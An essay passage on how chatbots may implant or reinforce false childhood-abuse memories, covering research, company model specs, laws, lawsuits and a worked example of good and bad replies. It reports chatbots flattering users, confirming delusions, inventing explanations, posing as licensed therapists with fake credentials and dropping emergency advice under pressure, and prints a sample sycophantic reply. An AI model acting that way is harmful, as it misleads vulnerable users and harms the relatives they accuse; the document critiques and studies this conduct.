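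Another experiment helps show how guesses become premises. The researchers asked a model a series of questions, either in one conversation or each in a fresh chat, and counted how many of a set of themes, such as punishment, shame and constraint, each answer contained. The first answers were equally full of these themes in both conditions. After that, the number rose slightly within continuous conversations and fell slightly across the fresh chats. Over ten questions, this would add up to less than one extra theme per answer, so the conversation added a little to a story that was already present in the first answers.

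Telling the models midway that their emotional account was wrong did not measurably reduce the themes, perhaps partly because the correction itself mentioned punishment and training. Telling them not to treat their earlier self-descriptions as factual memories worked better, cutting about two-thirds of a theme per answer, mostly in Gemini.

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable tendency to describe themselves in terms of a conflict between being useful and being constrained. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their list of themes includes training and limits on what the model may do. A model that accurately describes how developers made it therefore scores points on what they call a trauma index. Such descriptions would appear under every style of interview, whereas the shame and fear appeared mostly when the interviewer invited them.

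Chatbots may offer users the same kind of story, in which present difficulties go back to an early injury, but Khadangi and colleagues did not test what the models say about anyone else's life. The models might do this because they learned from therapy blogs and trauma memoirs, and can draw on that material when a user asks why she can't trust people. But playing a client is a different task from advising a user, and companies train their models specifically for conversations with people in distress. Researchers could test the idea by giving chatbots hundreds of descriptions of everyday problems that don't mention childhood, and counting how often the replies bring it up.

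### How common it is

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so we can't tell from this number how many people ChatGPT harmed. It also excludes people who are not psychotic but have come to believe something false about their families.

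Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the users' messages. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. About one conversation in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. For example, these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief.

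These averages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about programming, which rarely caused concern. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health and wellness, had a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, borrowed moral judgements or handing over personal decisions. The 8% includes conversations in which people only wanted Claude to write their texts to a date, as well as ones in which Claude declared someone's partner "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing one side. The most common subject of distorted beliefs was what other people think and feel.

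The classifier came within one level of human raters in more than 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe or the reverse. The researchers probably undercounted adopted beliefs, because they could count one only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not track whether stored user memory carried an idea from one month to the next.

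Neither company's figures count people who came to believe something new about their childhood. They would be hard to find in this kind of data. A woman who thanks a chatbot for helping her realise that her father was cold looks like a satisfied user, and she may be right about him.

Newer models seem to flatter people less. According to CBS, OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. That is a large improvement, but even a low rate matters over a long conversation. The concerning Claude conversations also came from December 2025, when most people were using a recent model. And sycophancy is only part of the problem, because it means agreeing with what the user already thinks. If Small's account is accurate, ChatGPT introduced the idea that they had known each other in earlier lives, and at first she thought it was crazy.

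## What companies, professional bodies and laws now ask of chatbots

The psychiatrists' rules of the 1990s applied to members of a profession, so they don't cover chatbots. The limits on what a chatbot may tell users about their past come mainly from its maker's written rules, and then from a handful of recent laws. Most of these documents deal with flattery, suicide and chatbots that pass as human, and contain much less about chatbots that offer their own explanations of someone's childhood.

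### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, describing how it intends its models to behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In October 2025 OpenAI extended its rules on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should affirm the user's feelings but not any "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. One example is a user who thinks television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model acknowledges that the user seems to have noticed a strong link, explains that people can see patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. In the forbidden reply, the model tells the user that the belief makes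 perfect sense and asks which channels do it.

The approved reply is close to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' instruction that doctors explore their doubts with the patient. But the example is easy, because newscasters cannot read minds. A woman who has begun to remember her uncle coming into her bedroom is describing something that does happen to children, and the chatbot cannot check whether it happened to her. If it treats her memory as ungrounded because she has no evidence, she may think it doesn't believe her, but if it treats the memory as grounded because it is plausible, it may confirm an event that never took place.

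In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly criticizes examples that OpenAI added a year later, because many have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in a difficult case.

The 2025 guidance on mental health also told models not to give diagnoses or pretend to know what the user is going through. It told them to encourage users with remarks such as "It takes a lot of strength to reach out about this", and never to change the subject or end the conversation. This is good advice for someone in crisis, but it is riskier for someone searching for a forgotten trauma, because the retractors' therapy groups also praised members' courage, and sometimes the best thing a helper can do is let the search end.

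OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. The rule on delusions was at the highest level, so no app developer or user could override it. The mental health guidance was at the user level, which Mowshowitz notes users can explicitly override. Neither rule clearly covers a remark such as "This sometimes comes from something that happened to you as a child," which is not a diagnosis and need not affirm a delusion.

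OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice, despite many small edits. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

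In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email the user might regret sending.

Suppose the woman asks for help with a letter accusing her uncle. The model could ask what she expects to happen in the family after he reads it, and whether anyone else might know something. It could then help her with whatever she decides. The College wanted a similar conversation to take place before a confrontation. However, OpenAI's passage is about what people want and decide, while the patients of the 1990s were misled about what had happened to them. A chatbot could leave every decision to the woman and still give her a wrong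 explanation of why she is afraid of men.

A change in August 2026 may address this problem more directly. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Why did my mother resent me?" contains such a premise, but it is much harder to spot than a wrong date because it sounds like something the user would know.

### A rule about saved guesses

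The new rules on context are the most useful part of the 2026 document for people who talk to ChatGPT about themselves. As Cornelißen describes them, a model should distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. It should save a one-off request as a lasting preference only if the user asks. When something is sensitive or unclear, it should state its assumption or ask. If a user asks how it used earlier conversations, it should answer fully and correctly.

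These rules address the case of the woman who needed help with a birthday message and was told three months later that, "as you know", she had grown up with an emotionally distant father. A model that followed the rules would have told her it had guessed this from her trouble with the message, or would not have mentioned her father in an answer about meetings.

The model can distinguish what a user said from a guess about the user only if the memory system stores the user's actual words, or at least labels guesses as guesses.

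### Policy and training

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that training overrode the rule because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In March 2026, OpenAI said it intends to train its models for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time spent on the site, but outsiders cannot easily verify a company's intentions.

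Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and character that the company wants its model to have. It tells Claude not to be sycophantic or flatter people. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people think well by their own lights. The company uses the document in training but accepts that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

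A model with good judgement could handle cases that no rule anticipates. The history of recovered memory is a reason not to rely on judgement alone, because many of the therapists sincerely wanted to help but did not know that a question can create a memory.

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in conversations where people ask Claude for guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, where users typically describe someone who is not there to give their side. The company then wrote artificial relationship conversations for use in training. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

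This is encouraging because it shows that a developer can find and reduce a specific fault. But a sycophancy rate would probably not count a case in which someone asks how to get through Christmas with her mother and Claude volunteers that the mother sounds like a narcissist.

### Therapy bots and companions

Dedicated therapy chatbots have a narrower purpose. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, the 2026 editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, says that the makers of Wysa and Woebot label them as supplements to a licensed professional's care, and that both have safeguards that direct users in crisis to emergency help. Their prepared scripts also give some protection against suggestion, but no rule requires that protection, and it could be lost if a maker switched to a model that composes its own replies.

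Companion apps have a different aim. Replika has advertised its companion as "always on your side", which is a comforting promise to a lonely person. But if a user is angry with her brother, a companion that always takes her side cannot be neutral about what he did.

The editorial cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms claimed to be licensed therapists and made up degrees and licence numbers. In June 2025 a coalition of consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of every state to investigate both companies.

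The chatbots also told users that their conversations were confidential, although the companies' privacy policies allowed the companies to use the chats for training and marketing. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July 2025 that the law did not protect the confidentiality of conversations with ChatGPT. The College had been willing to let some doubtful memories go unquestioned as long as they stayed in the consulting room. But as soon as a user types a half-formed suspicion about a relative into a chatbot, there is a written record of it on a company's servers.

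### What psychologists advise

In November 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA, 2025) published a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. The APA advises people not to rely on them for psychotherapy, though it accepts that they may be useful alongside it. It warns that a sycophantic chatbot can entrench a user's false beliefs, whereas trained professionals both support and challenge their patients.

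Several of the APA's recommendations to developers would make suggestion less dangerous. It wants independent audits before release and regular human review of a representative sample of conversations afterwards. It also asks developers to limit a chatbot's memory because, it says, memory creates the illusion of a continuous relationship. The same limit would stop a bad guess in one conversation from shaping an answer months later.

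None of the recommendations mentions leading questions, memory recovery or false memories, which is surprising because the same association appointed a working group on these subjects in the 1990s. Perhaps suicide and delusions seemed more urgent. The advisory also describes chatbots as amplifying vulnerabilities that people already have, which makes it easy to overlook a belief that the user did not have before the conversation.

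The association followed this with a survey of 1,242 American psychologists in April 2026. According to APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. Forty-one percent of the psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots said patients used the chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 15% reported patients developing distorted thinking or delusions. The response rate was only 6.3%, so psychologists with strong views about chatbots may be overrepresented.

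A new guide for users, released with the survey, advises them to check mental health information with a professional and to ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking or offer other perspectives. This could help someone who is still unsure, but a user who has no doubts is unlikely to ask. A chatbot that challenges on request may also challenge a true memory as readily as a false one. Professional rules make the therapist responsible for raising other perspectives, so that the patient does not have to ask the therapist to reconsider an interpretation.

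Psychologists are also supposed to ask their patients about chatbots. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) reports advice to ask with curiosity and without judgement. Tom Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, told the station that people often tell chatbots what they are afraid to tell anyone else.

A chat transcript could be especially useful to a therapist whose patient has a new memory. If the memory first came up in a chat, the patient may still have the transcript, and the two of them can check whether the patient or the chatbot mentioned abuse first, though not whether the abuse happened. Almost none of the retractors could check who had raised the idea.

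### What the laws cover

Illinois has the strictest of the American laws. Since August 2025 it has banned offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The law's definition of therapeutic communication includes reflecting a client's thoughts and emotions, so an Illinois clinic probably could not legally use even a carefully scripted chatbot like ELIZA.

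The Illinois law exempts self-help material that is not presented as therapy. Under that exemption, ChatGPT can discuss a user's childhood at length. The editorial describes the same loophole elsewhere, since companies can present their products as life advice, coaching or support.

California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Children get further protections, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A separate California law prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly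 that they are not human.

These laws address crisis response, disclosure and licensing, so a companion chatbot could comply with all of them and still ask a user every evening what her father did to her. Reminding her that she is talking to a machine may not help much. In the MIT robbery experiment, participants knew they were dealing with an AI police chatbot and still accepted its false details.

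The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. When an advisory committee discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any that used generative AI. Authorisation would require evidence of safety, which could in principle include tests for suggestion. But general assistants and wellness apps avoid the process by making no medical claims. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in the editorial, companies have a reason to avoid it because new chatbots appear weekly, and most companies must choose between seeking approval and "staying relevant".

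The European Union comes closest to regulating suggestion itself. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover a chatbot designed to turn users against their families, but probably not one that did this by accident. The suggestions in recovered memory therapy were also mostly unintended. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI.

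### The old rules beside the new

The psychiatrists' rules and the chatbot documents overlap most on how to treat a belief the user already holds and least on how to avoid creating one.

| Rule from the 1990s | Nearest counterpart for chatbots | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Do not infer forgotten abuse from symptoms | OpenAI (2025): give no diagnoses | Partial: a guess about the past is not a diagnosis |
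| Do not search for memories the patient does not have | None | – |
| Avoid leading questions and unintended cues | Company rules against sycophancy; the EU ban on manipulation | Weak: the first concerns agreement, the second deliberate techniques |
| Do not prejudge whether a memory is true or what caused the distress | OpenAI (2025): affirm feelings, not ungrounded beliefs | Partial: unclear for plausible beliefs |
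| Let patients reach their own conclusions | OpenAI's 2026 passage on agency | Partial: mainly about wants and decisions |
| Discuss the consequences before a confrontation | The same passage | Close |
| Rarely discourage contact with the family | OpenAI (2025): support users' real-world ties | Close |
| Train and supervise the helper | APA: audits and regular review of conversations | Close, but only a recommendation |
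| Act if other children may be at risk | APA: have a procedure for disclosures of maltreatment | Partial: only a recommendation, with no duty to inform social services |

The empty row is the most important gap. If a user asks a chatbot to guide her back to her childhood bedroom and help her see who is at the door, she is asking for guided imagery, which the College told psychiatrists to avoid. These documents contain no specific instruction for the chatbot to decline. OpenAI's emphasis on serving the user's intentions might even make the chatbot more likely to help, because the request looks harmless.

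Another gap concerns the people users talk about. The psychiatrists recognised some duties to an accused relative, such as being willing to meet the family. OpenAI's value of care extends to people affected by a model's work, and a chatbot could apply this by treating the user's account as only one side of the story. But a father accused in a chat has no way to correct the chatbot's conclusions about him, and will probably never learn of them.

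The newer documents also cover issues the old ones did not need to, such as saved notes and a chatbot's availability at any hour. A therapist's patient usually had a week between sessions to think or talk to someone else.

### Lawsuits over what a chatbot encouraged

In the 1990s, lawsuits probably changed therapists' behaviour at least as much as guidelines did. The editorial's main example from the chatbot era is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Her claims included negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided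 whether the company was liable.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in November 2025 for the harm he suffered after conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. His position is like that of Patricia Burgus, who came to believe under a psychiatrist's care that she had belonged to a satanic cult, and later sued the psychiatrist.

The other case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusions that his mother was spying on him through a printer and had tried to poison him. Like Gary Ramona, Adams was the person the belief was about, not the one receiving help. The suit therefore tests whether a chatbot's maker has any legal duty to the people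 its users discuss.

Soelberg's beliefs were psychotic and led to a death. A father whose daughter stops calling after a chatbot explains her childhood to her would have a much weaker claim. Her belief might be true, she might have reached it without the chatbot, and courts do not usually compensate parents for losing contact with an adult child. He would also need the conversations, which are in her account. Even Adams's estate says OpenAI has refused to give it Soelberg's full chat history.

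## A worked conversation: "Did something happen to me that I have forgotten?"

The written rules for chatbots leave out most of what psychiatrists learned about suggestion, so this section applies the psychiatrists' rules to an example message. Suppose a thirty-year-old woman writes to a general-purpose chatbot, "Whenever my uncle visits I panic, and I remember almost nothing from before I was eight. Was I abused?" She brings up abuse herself, so the chatbot can't avoid the subject, but she doesn't say who might have abused her.

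### Three replies

A sycophantic chatbot might confirm her suspicion:

| Line of the reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. Panic like yours is very common in survivors of abuse." | Reinforces her suspicion, and omits how common panic is in everyone else |
| "Your body remembers what your mind had to hide." | Introduces a hidden event, and repression as the reason she can't recall it |
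| "Seeing your uncle is bringing it back." | Introduces the uncle as the abuser |
| "I believe you, and it takes courage to face this." | Reinforces a claim she hasn't made, since she only asked a question |
| "When you picture his house, what do you see first?" | Introduces a search for images, and a place to search |

In five lines, the reply gives her someone to blame, a theory of why she can't remember what he did, and a first exercise for remembering it, and she might well give it a thumbs-up.

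A chatbot could also dismiss the idea:

| Line of the reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "There's no sign that you were abused." | Introduces a conclusion without evidence |
| "Panic attacks usually come from stress, and everyone forgets their early childhood." | Introduces stress as the cause; the second half is roughly true |
| "Some relatives are just hard to be around." | Introduces the idea that her fear is trivial |
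| "I wouldn't mention this to your family." | Closes off the people most likely to know what happened |

This sounds more sensible, but it also answers a question the chatbot can't answer. If someone did abuse her, the chatbot has told her to keep quiet.

A neutral reply can still be useful:

| Line of the reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "That sounds frightening. I can't tell from this whether you were abused, and nobody else could either." | Takes the fear seriously and leaves the question open |
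| "Many people remember little from those years, so the gap doesn't tell us either way." | Gives a fact that weakens one clue without ruling out abuse |
| "Panic around one person can come from something he did, from how he treats you now, or from dreading another attack." | Introduces several explanations and favours none |
| "What do you notice just before it starts?" | Asks about the present and leaves the answer to her |
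| "If you do remember something that worries you, you can tell me. You also don't have to be alone with him." | Leaves room for a disclosure, and gives advice that is safe whatever happened |

Even this reply has some influence on her. It says openly what she had only implied, that her uncle may have done something, and the offer to hear about a worrying memory might start her looking for one. But without those lines, the reply would do little to help a woman whose uncle did abuse her.

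### Why her symptoms can't settle it

The panic is weak evidence of abuse. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 10% of adults were abused as children, and that a symptom affects 60% of those who were abused and 40% of those who weren't. Someone with the symptom would then have about a 14% chance of having been abused, compared with 10% for adults overall.

The quickest way to work this out is with odds, which also make it easy to change the assumptions. Before anyone considers the symptom, the odds of abuse are 1 to 9. The symptom is 1.5 times as common among abused people as among others, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5. That makes them 1 to 6, or one chance in seven.

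Real rates of abuse vary widely between countries. *Disease burden attributable to intimate partner violence against females and sexual violence against children*, a global analysis, estimates that the share of women and girls over 15 who experienced sexual violence in childhood ranges from 7% in Montenegro to 42% in the worst-affected country. With the same symptom, the woman's chance of having been abused would be about 10% at the lower rate and 52% at the higher one, so where she grew up would affect the estimate more than her panic does.

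A chatbot might point to several symptoms at once. If each were as informative as this one and all were independent, it would take six to bring the chance above half, and a long checklist can easily include six. Madill and Holch (2004), in *A range of memory possibilities*, mention low self-esteem, anxiety, depression, nightmares and fear of the dark among the supposed effects of abuse. But these problems often occur together in people who were never abused, so each additional one adds less evidence than the one before. People also see links they expect to see. In a classic experiment that Madill and Holch describe, clinicians believed that suspicious people draw eyes in a particular way, and they kept seeing this link after the evidence had contradicted it.

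Panic that comes only with one relative may be a stronger clue than a general symptom. To know how much stronger, researchers would need to find out how many people who were never abused also dread a particular relative. And if someone did abuse her, it may not have been the uncle. One of Mollon's patients accused her father, and her sister later said the abuser was their grandfather.

The missing years are even weaker evidence. Most people remember nothing from before about age three or four, as *The Fate of Childhood Memories* notes, so she would have nearly half of her gap anyway. Gaps after that age are common too. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) asked students at the University of Michigan whether they were unable to remember large parts of their childhood after age five. Among those who answered before doing anything else, 37% said yes.

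Other students first had to recall childhood events. After recalling four, 19% said that large parts were missing. After recalling twelve, 46% said so, although they had just remembered three times as many events. They seem to have taken the difficulty of the task as a sign of a poor memory. When Winkielman and colleagues told another group beforehand that most people find the task difficult, 27% said that large parts were missing. Each group had 30 people or fewer, and the benefit of the warning was statistically borderline. Still, a chatbot that asks the woman to list everything she can remember from primary school could leave her more convinced that something is missing.

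### A dream, an exercise and a confrontation

A week later the woman writes that she has dreamed of a man's shoes outside her bedroom door. If the chatbot asks whether she recognises the shoes, it treats the dream as a record of real events and invites her to name their owner. It could answer instead: "That sounds like a horrible dream. You've had this question on your mind all week, so you could easily dream about it. We can't tell from the dream whether anything happened."

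Madill and Holch summarise seven cases in which patients seem to have formed false memories of sexual abuse during therapy without anyone intending it. The methods involved included dream interpretation, hypnosis and guided imagery. They also cite an experiment in which clients acted more outgoing after therapists asked about their outgoing side. A listener who already has a theory can therefore produce some of the evidence for it, so if the chatbot asks only about the uncle, the user's answers will be mostly about him.

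The woman then asks the chatbot to talk her down the hallway so that she can see who is wearing the shoes. This is guided imagery, and the chatbot should decline. In a study of 276 people that Madill and Holch describe, participants briefly imagined childhood incidents such as breaking a window or being rescued by a lifeguard. Two weeks later, they had become more confident that these incidents had happened to them, compared with incidents they had not imagined.

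*Manipulating the reported age in earliest memories in a Dutch community sample* describes an experiment by Malinoski and Lynn that used stronger methods. Participants first reported earliest memories from an average age of 3.7. After extensive probing with suggestion and visualisation, they reported memories from an average age of 1.6, which is too early to be plausible. People resist suggestions that seem implausible to them, but this woman already suspects that something happened in that house.

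The chatbot should explain its refusal, because otherwise she may think it doesn't believe her. It could say, "Imagining a scene can make it feel like a memory, whether or not it happened. If something did happen, imagining it would make it harder for you to tell what you really remember. I can help you with the panic tonight, though." This explanation applies whether or not her uncle abused her.

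Finally she says she will confront him on Sunday. She is an adult and may do so. The chatbot can ask what she would do if he denied it, and who would be with her. It can also point out that he would probably deny it whether or not he was guilty, so she could lose much of her family and still not know whether it happened.

She may learn more from someone who was there, but how she asks matters. "What do you remember about his visits?" lets her sister answer from her own memory. "Did he do it to you too?" is a leading question, so a yes would be weaker corroboration. The chatbot should explain this, since users who have come to believe something can suggest it to the people they ask.

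### If she has always remembered, or a child may be at risk

Suppose her first message had said that she has always remembered her uncle coming into her bed when she was seven. The psychiatrists' rules on recovering memories were not written for cases like hers, and a lecture on false memory would be insulting. The chatbot can say it is sorry he did that to her and that it would make sense for his visits to frighten her. It should still avoid adding anything to her account, which was the mistake Lynn Price Gondolf's therapist made.

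She may also have always remembered something ambiguous, such as her uncle insisting on bathing her, and only now be wondering about it. In that case she knows what happened but is unsure what it meant. The chatbot can help her think that through, including what was normal in the family at the time, without deciding it for her.

The priorities change if a child may be in danger now. If the woman remembers her uncle abusing her, and her niece spends weekends with him, the chatbot should say plainly that the girl may be at risk and help the woman contact a child protection service. She doesn't need proof, because investigating is the service's job. Her panic alone is not evidence against him. If that is all she has, the chatbot can ask whether the girl has said or done anything that worries her, and mention that she can discuss a concern with a child protection helpline before accusing anyone.

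*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for chatbots that talk with teenagers, already sets a standard for such replies. Twelve clinicians helped develop it. When a teenager describes possible abuse, the chatbot should acknowledge the concern without blame, check for immediate danger and suggest a realistic way to get protection. It should consider that the adults at home may be unsafe, and not make the teenager solely responsible for watching, confronting or rescuing anyone. Most of this would apply to the woman and her niece too.

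The chatbot also has to keep to its advice when she has second thoughts. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical chatbots on WhatsApp, describes a chatbot that correctly told a simulated patient to get emergency care, then withdrew that advice when the patient played down the symptom without giving any new information. If the woman writes, "I'm probably overreacting," she has told the chatbot nothing new about her niece.

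### Objections to neutrality

Survivors have reason to distrust a listener who won't take their side. The global analysis estimates that about a billion people over 15 had experienced sexual violence as children. *A Case Study on Drug Assisted Psychotherapy* acknowledges that some people deny real abuse out of shame or fear. The woman with the uncle may clearly remember what he did, and may be testing how the chatbot reacts when she asks whether she was abused. If it tells her only that nobody can know, she may never raise the subject again. The American Psychiatric Association considers it well documented that dismissing true accounts and accepting false ones both harm patients.

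This is a good reason to include the line inviting her to say what she remembers, but not to tell her that she was abused, because a woman who remembers the abuse doesn't need to hear that from a chatbot. The chatbot also shouldn't treat every returning memory as suspect, since researchers have corroborated some that returned outside therapy. Neutrality will disappoint someone with a true recovered memory and no corroboration, who hopes to hear "I believe you" and instead hears "I believe that you remember this." I think the chatbot should stay neutral anyway, because if it said "I believe you" to her, it would also say it to people who are mistaken.

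A chatbot can be neutral about her past and still tell her what researchers know about panic and memory. This answers another complaint, that people come to a chatbot for information and don't want to be asked their own questions. The neutral reply contains more accurate information than either of the others.

The chatbot's choice of facts matters. Winkielman and Schwarz (2001), in *How Pleasant Was Your Childhood?*, asked 395 students to recall either four or twelve childhood events. Some then read that unpleasant periods fade from memory because people avoid thinking about them, while others read that pleasant periods fade because there is little in them to dwell on. Among the students who had struggled to recall twelve events, those who read that unpleasant periods fade rated their childhoods less happy than the others did (10.2 versus 12.0, on a scale from −11 to 19).

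The difference was small, but it came from a single paragraph, which included a warning that the idea might not apply to people in general. "Your mind had to hide it" is a much stronger version of the same idea. Winkielman and Schwarz recommend telling clients that most people find it hard to recall childhood events.

A more practical objection is that directive treatments work. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is directive, since it teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do, and chatbots can deliver some of it. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, but had no detectable effect on anxiety, which is this woman's problem.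 Eight of the ten chatbots used prewritten replies rather than composing their own.

The best-known trial of a chatbot that composes its own replies tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues based on CBT. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and anxiety fell by 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot.

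People on a waiting list get no attention, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the therapy and how much from having something to talk to. Another trial suggests that having something to talk to could account for a large part. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depression by nearly the same amount on one of two measures, but the study was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the therapy chatbot.

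Staff also supervised Therabot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that they intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) says Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, with several more trials finishing or about to start.

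All of this is compatible with neutrality about the past, because CBT mostly works on present problems. Without knowing why the panic began, a chatbot can tell the woman how to get through a panic attack and ask her to write down what she fears will happen when her uncle arrives.

Directive advice can still assume an answer to her question. CBT often treats fear by having people gradually face what they avoid, which for her would mean spending time with her uncle, and that is good advice only if he is safe. Therabot's makers give "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way" as a sample reply to an anxious user. That reply is harmless for someone who has too much work, but it would prompt this woman to look for a cause. In the French survey that Brewin describes, recovered memories were most common in behaviour therapy, so focusing on the present doesn't guarantee that nobody will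 look for hidden memories.

Delusions and danger do call for plain disagreement, which chatbots don't reliably provide. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which popular chatbots tended to respond inappropriately or unhelpfully to messages containing signs of psychosis. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that all 24 models tested systematically failed to correct false statements that began with "I believe that".

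But the chatbot should stay neutral only about things it can't know. If the woman says that her uncle reads her thoughts through the television, the chatbot should gently tell her that he can't and encourage her to see a doctor soon. If she says that hypnosis has given her a memory from the age of six months, it can tell her that adults don't retain memories from that age. Someone may still have hurt her when she was a baby. If she plans to take a knife with her on Sunday, it should tell her not to go.

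### A test for suggestion

Developers could test whether a chatbot behaves this way with simulated users who have fixed histories. Suppose four simulated women send the same message, "I panic when my uncle visits." Nothing happened to the first. The second woman's uncle once locked her in a shed as a joke. The third woman's uncle abused her and she has forgotten, but her sister knows. The fourth woman's uncle also abused her, but she has always remembered, and she is waiting to see how the chatbot responds. The chatbot can't tell these women apart, so its first reply has to be safe for all of them.

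*SAFE-Teen* is the closest existing test. It starts from 106 scenarios, mostly based on clinical experience, and a language model plays the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points, Mock and colleagues copy the conversation and continue each copy differently. For example, when the chatbot sets a limit, the teenager accepts it in one copy and keeps pressing in another. They ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, half of them with added instructions that said the user was a teenager and explained how to keep teenagers safe. The chatbots failed 43% of the applicable safety criteria without these instructions and 25% with them.

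Pressing the chatbots raised the rate at which they wrongly gave mental health diagnoses by 11.8 percentage points without the instructions and by 9.9 points with them. The woman with the uncle might press in the same way by writing, "Just tell me what you honestly think." But a chatbot can avoid every diagnosis and still tell her that her body remembers, so testing for suggestion requires separate measures.

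The simplest measure is who first mentions abuse, which anyone can check in the transcript. On its own, this would reward a chatbot that never discusses abuse, so the test should also check whether the woman who has always remembered her abuse gets a chance to say so. Another measure is whether the chatbot offers rival explanations, and still does so after the dream comes up.

Certainty is harder to measure because asking about it changes the conversation. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, avoids this by copying a conversation, adding the same neutral message to each copy, scoring the reply and discarding the copy. A tester could do this after the first, tenth and twentieth exchanges, each time asking the copy how likely it is that the uncle abused her. If the estimate rises when she has provided no new evidence, the chatbot is treating its own guesses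 as facts.

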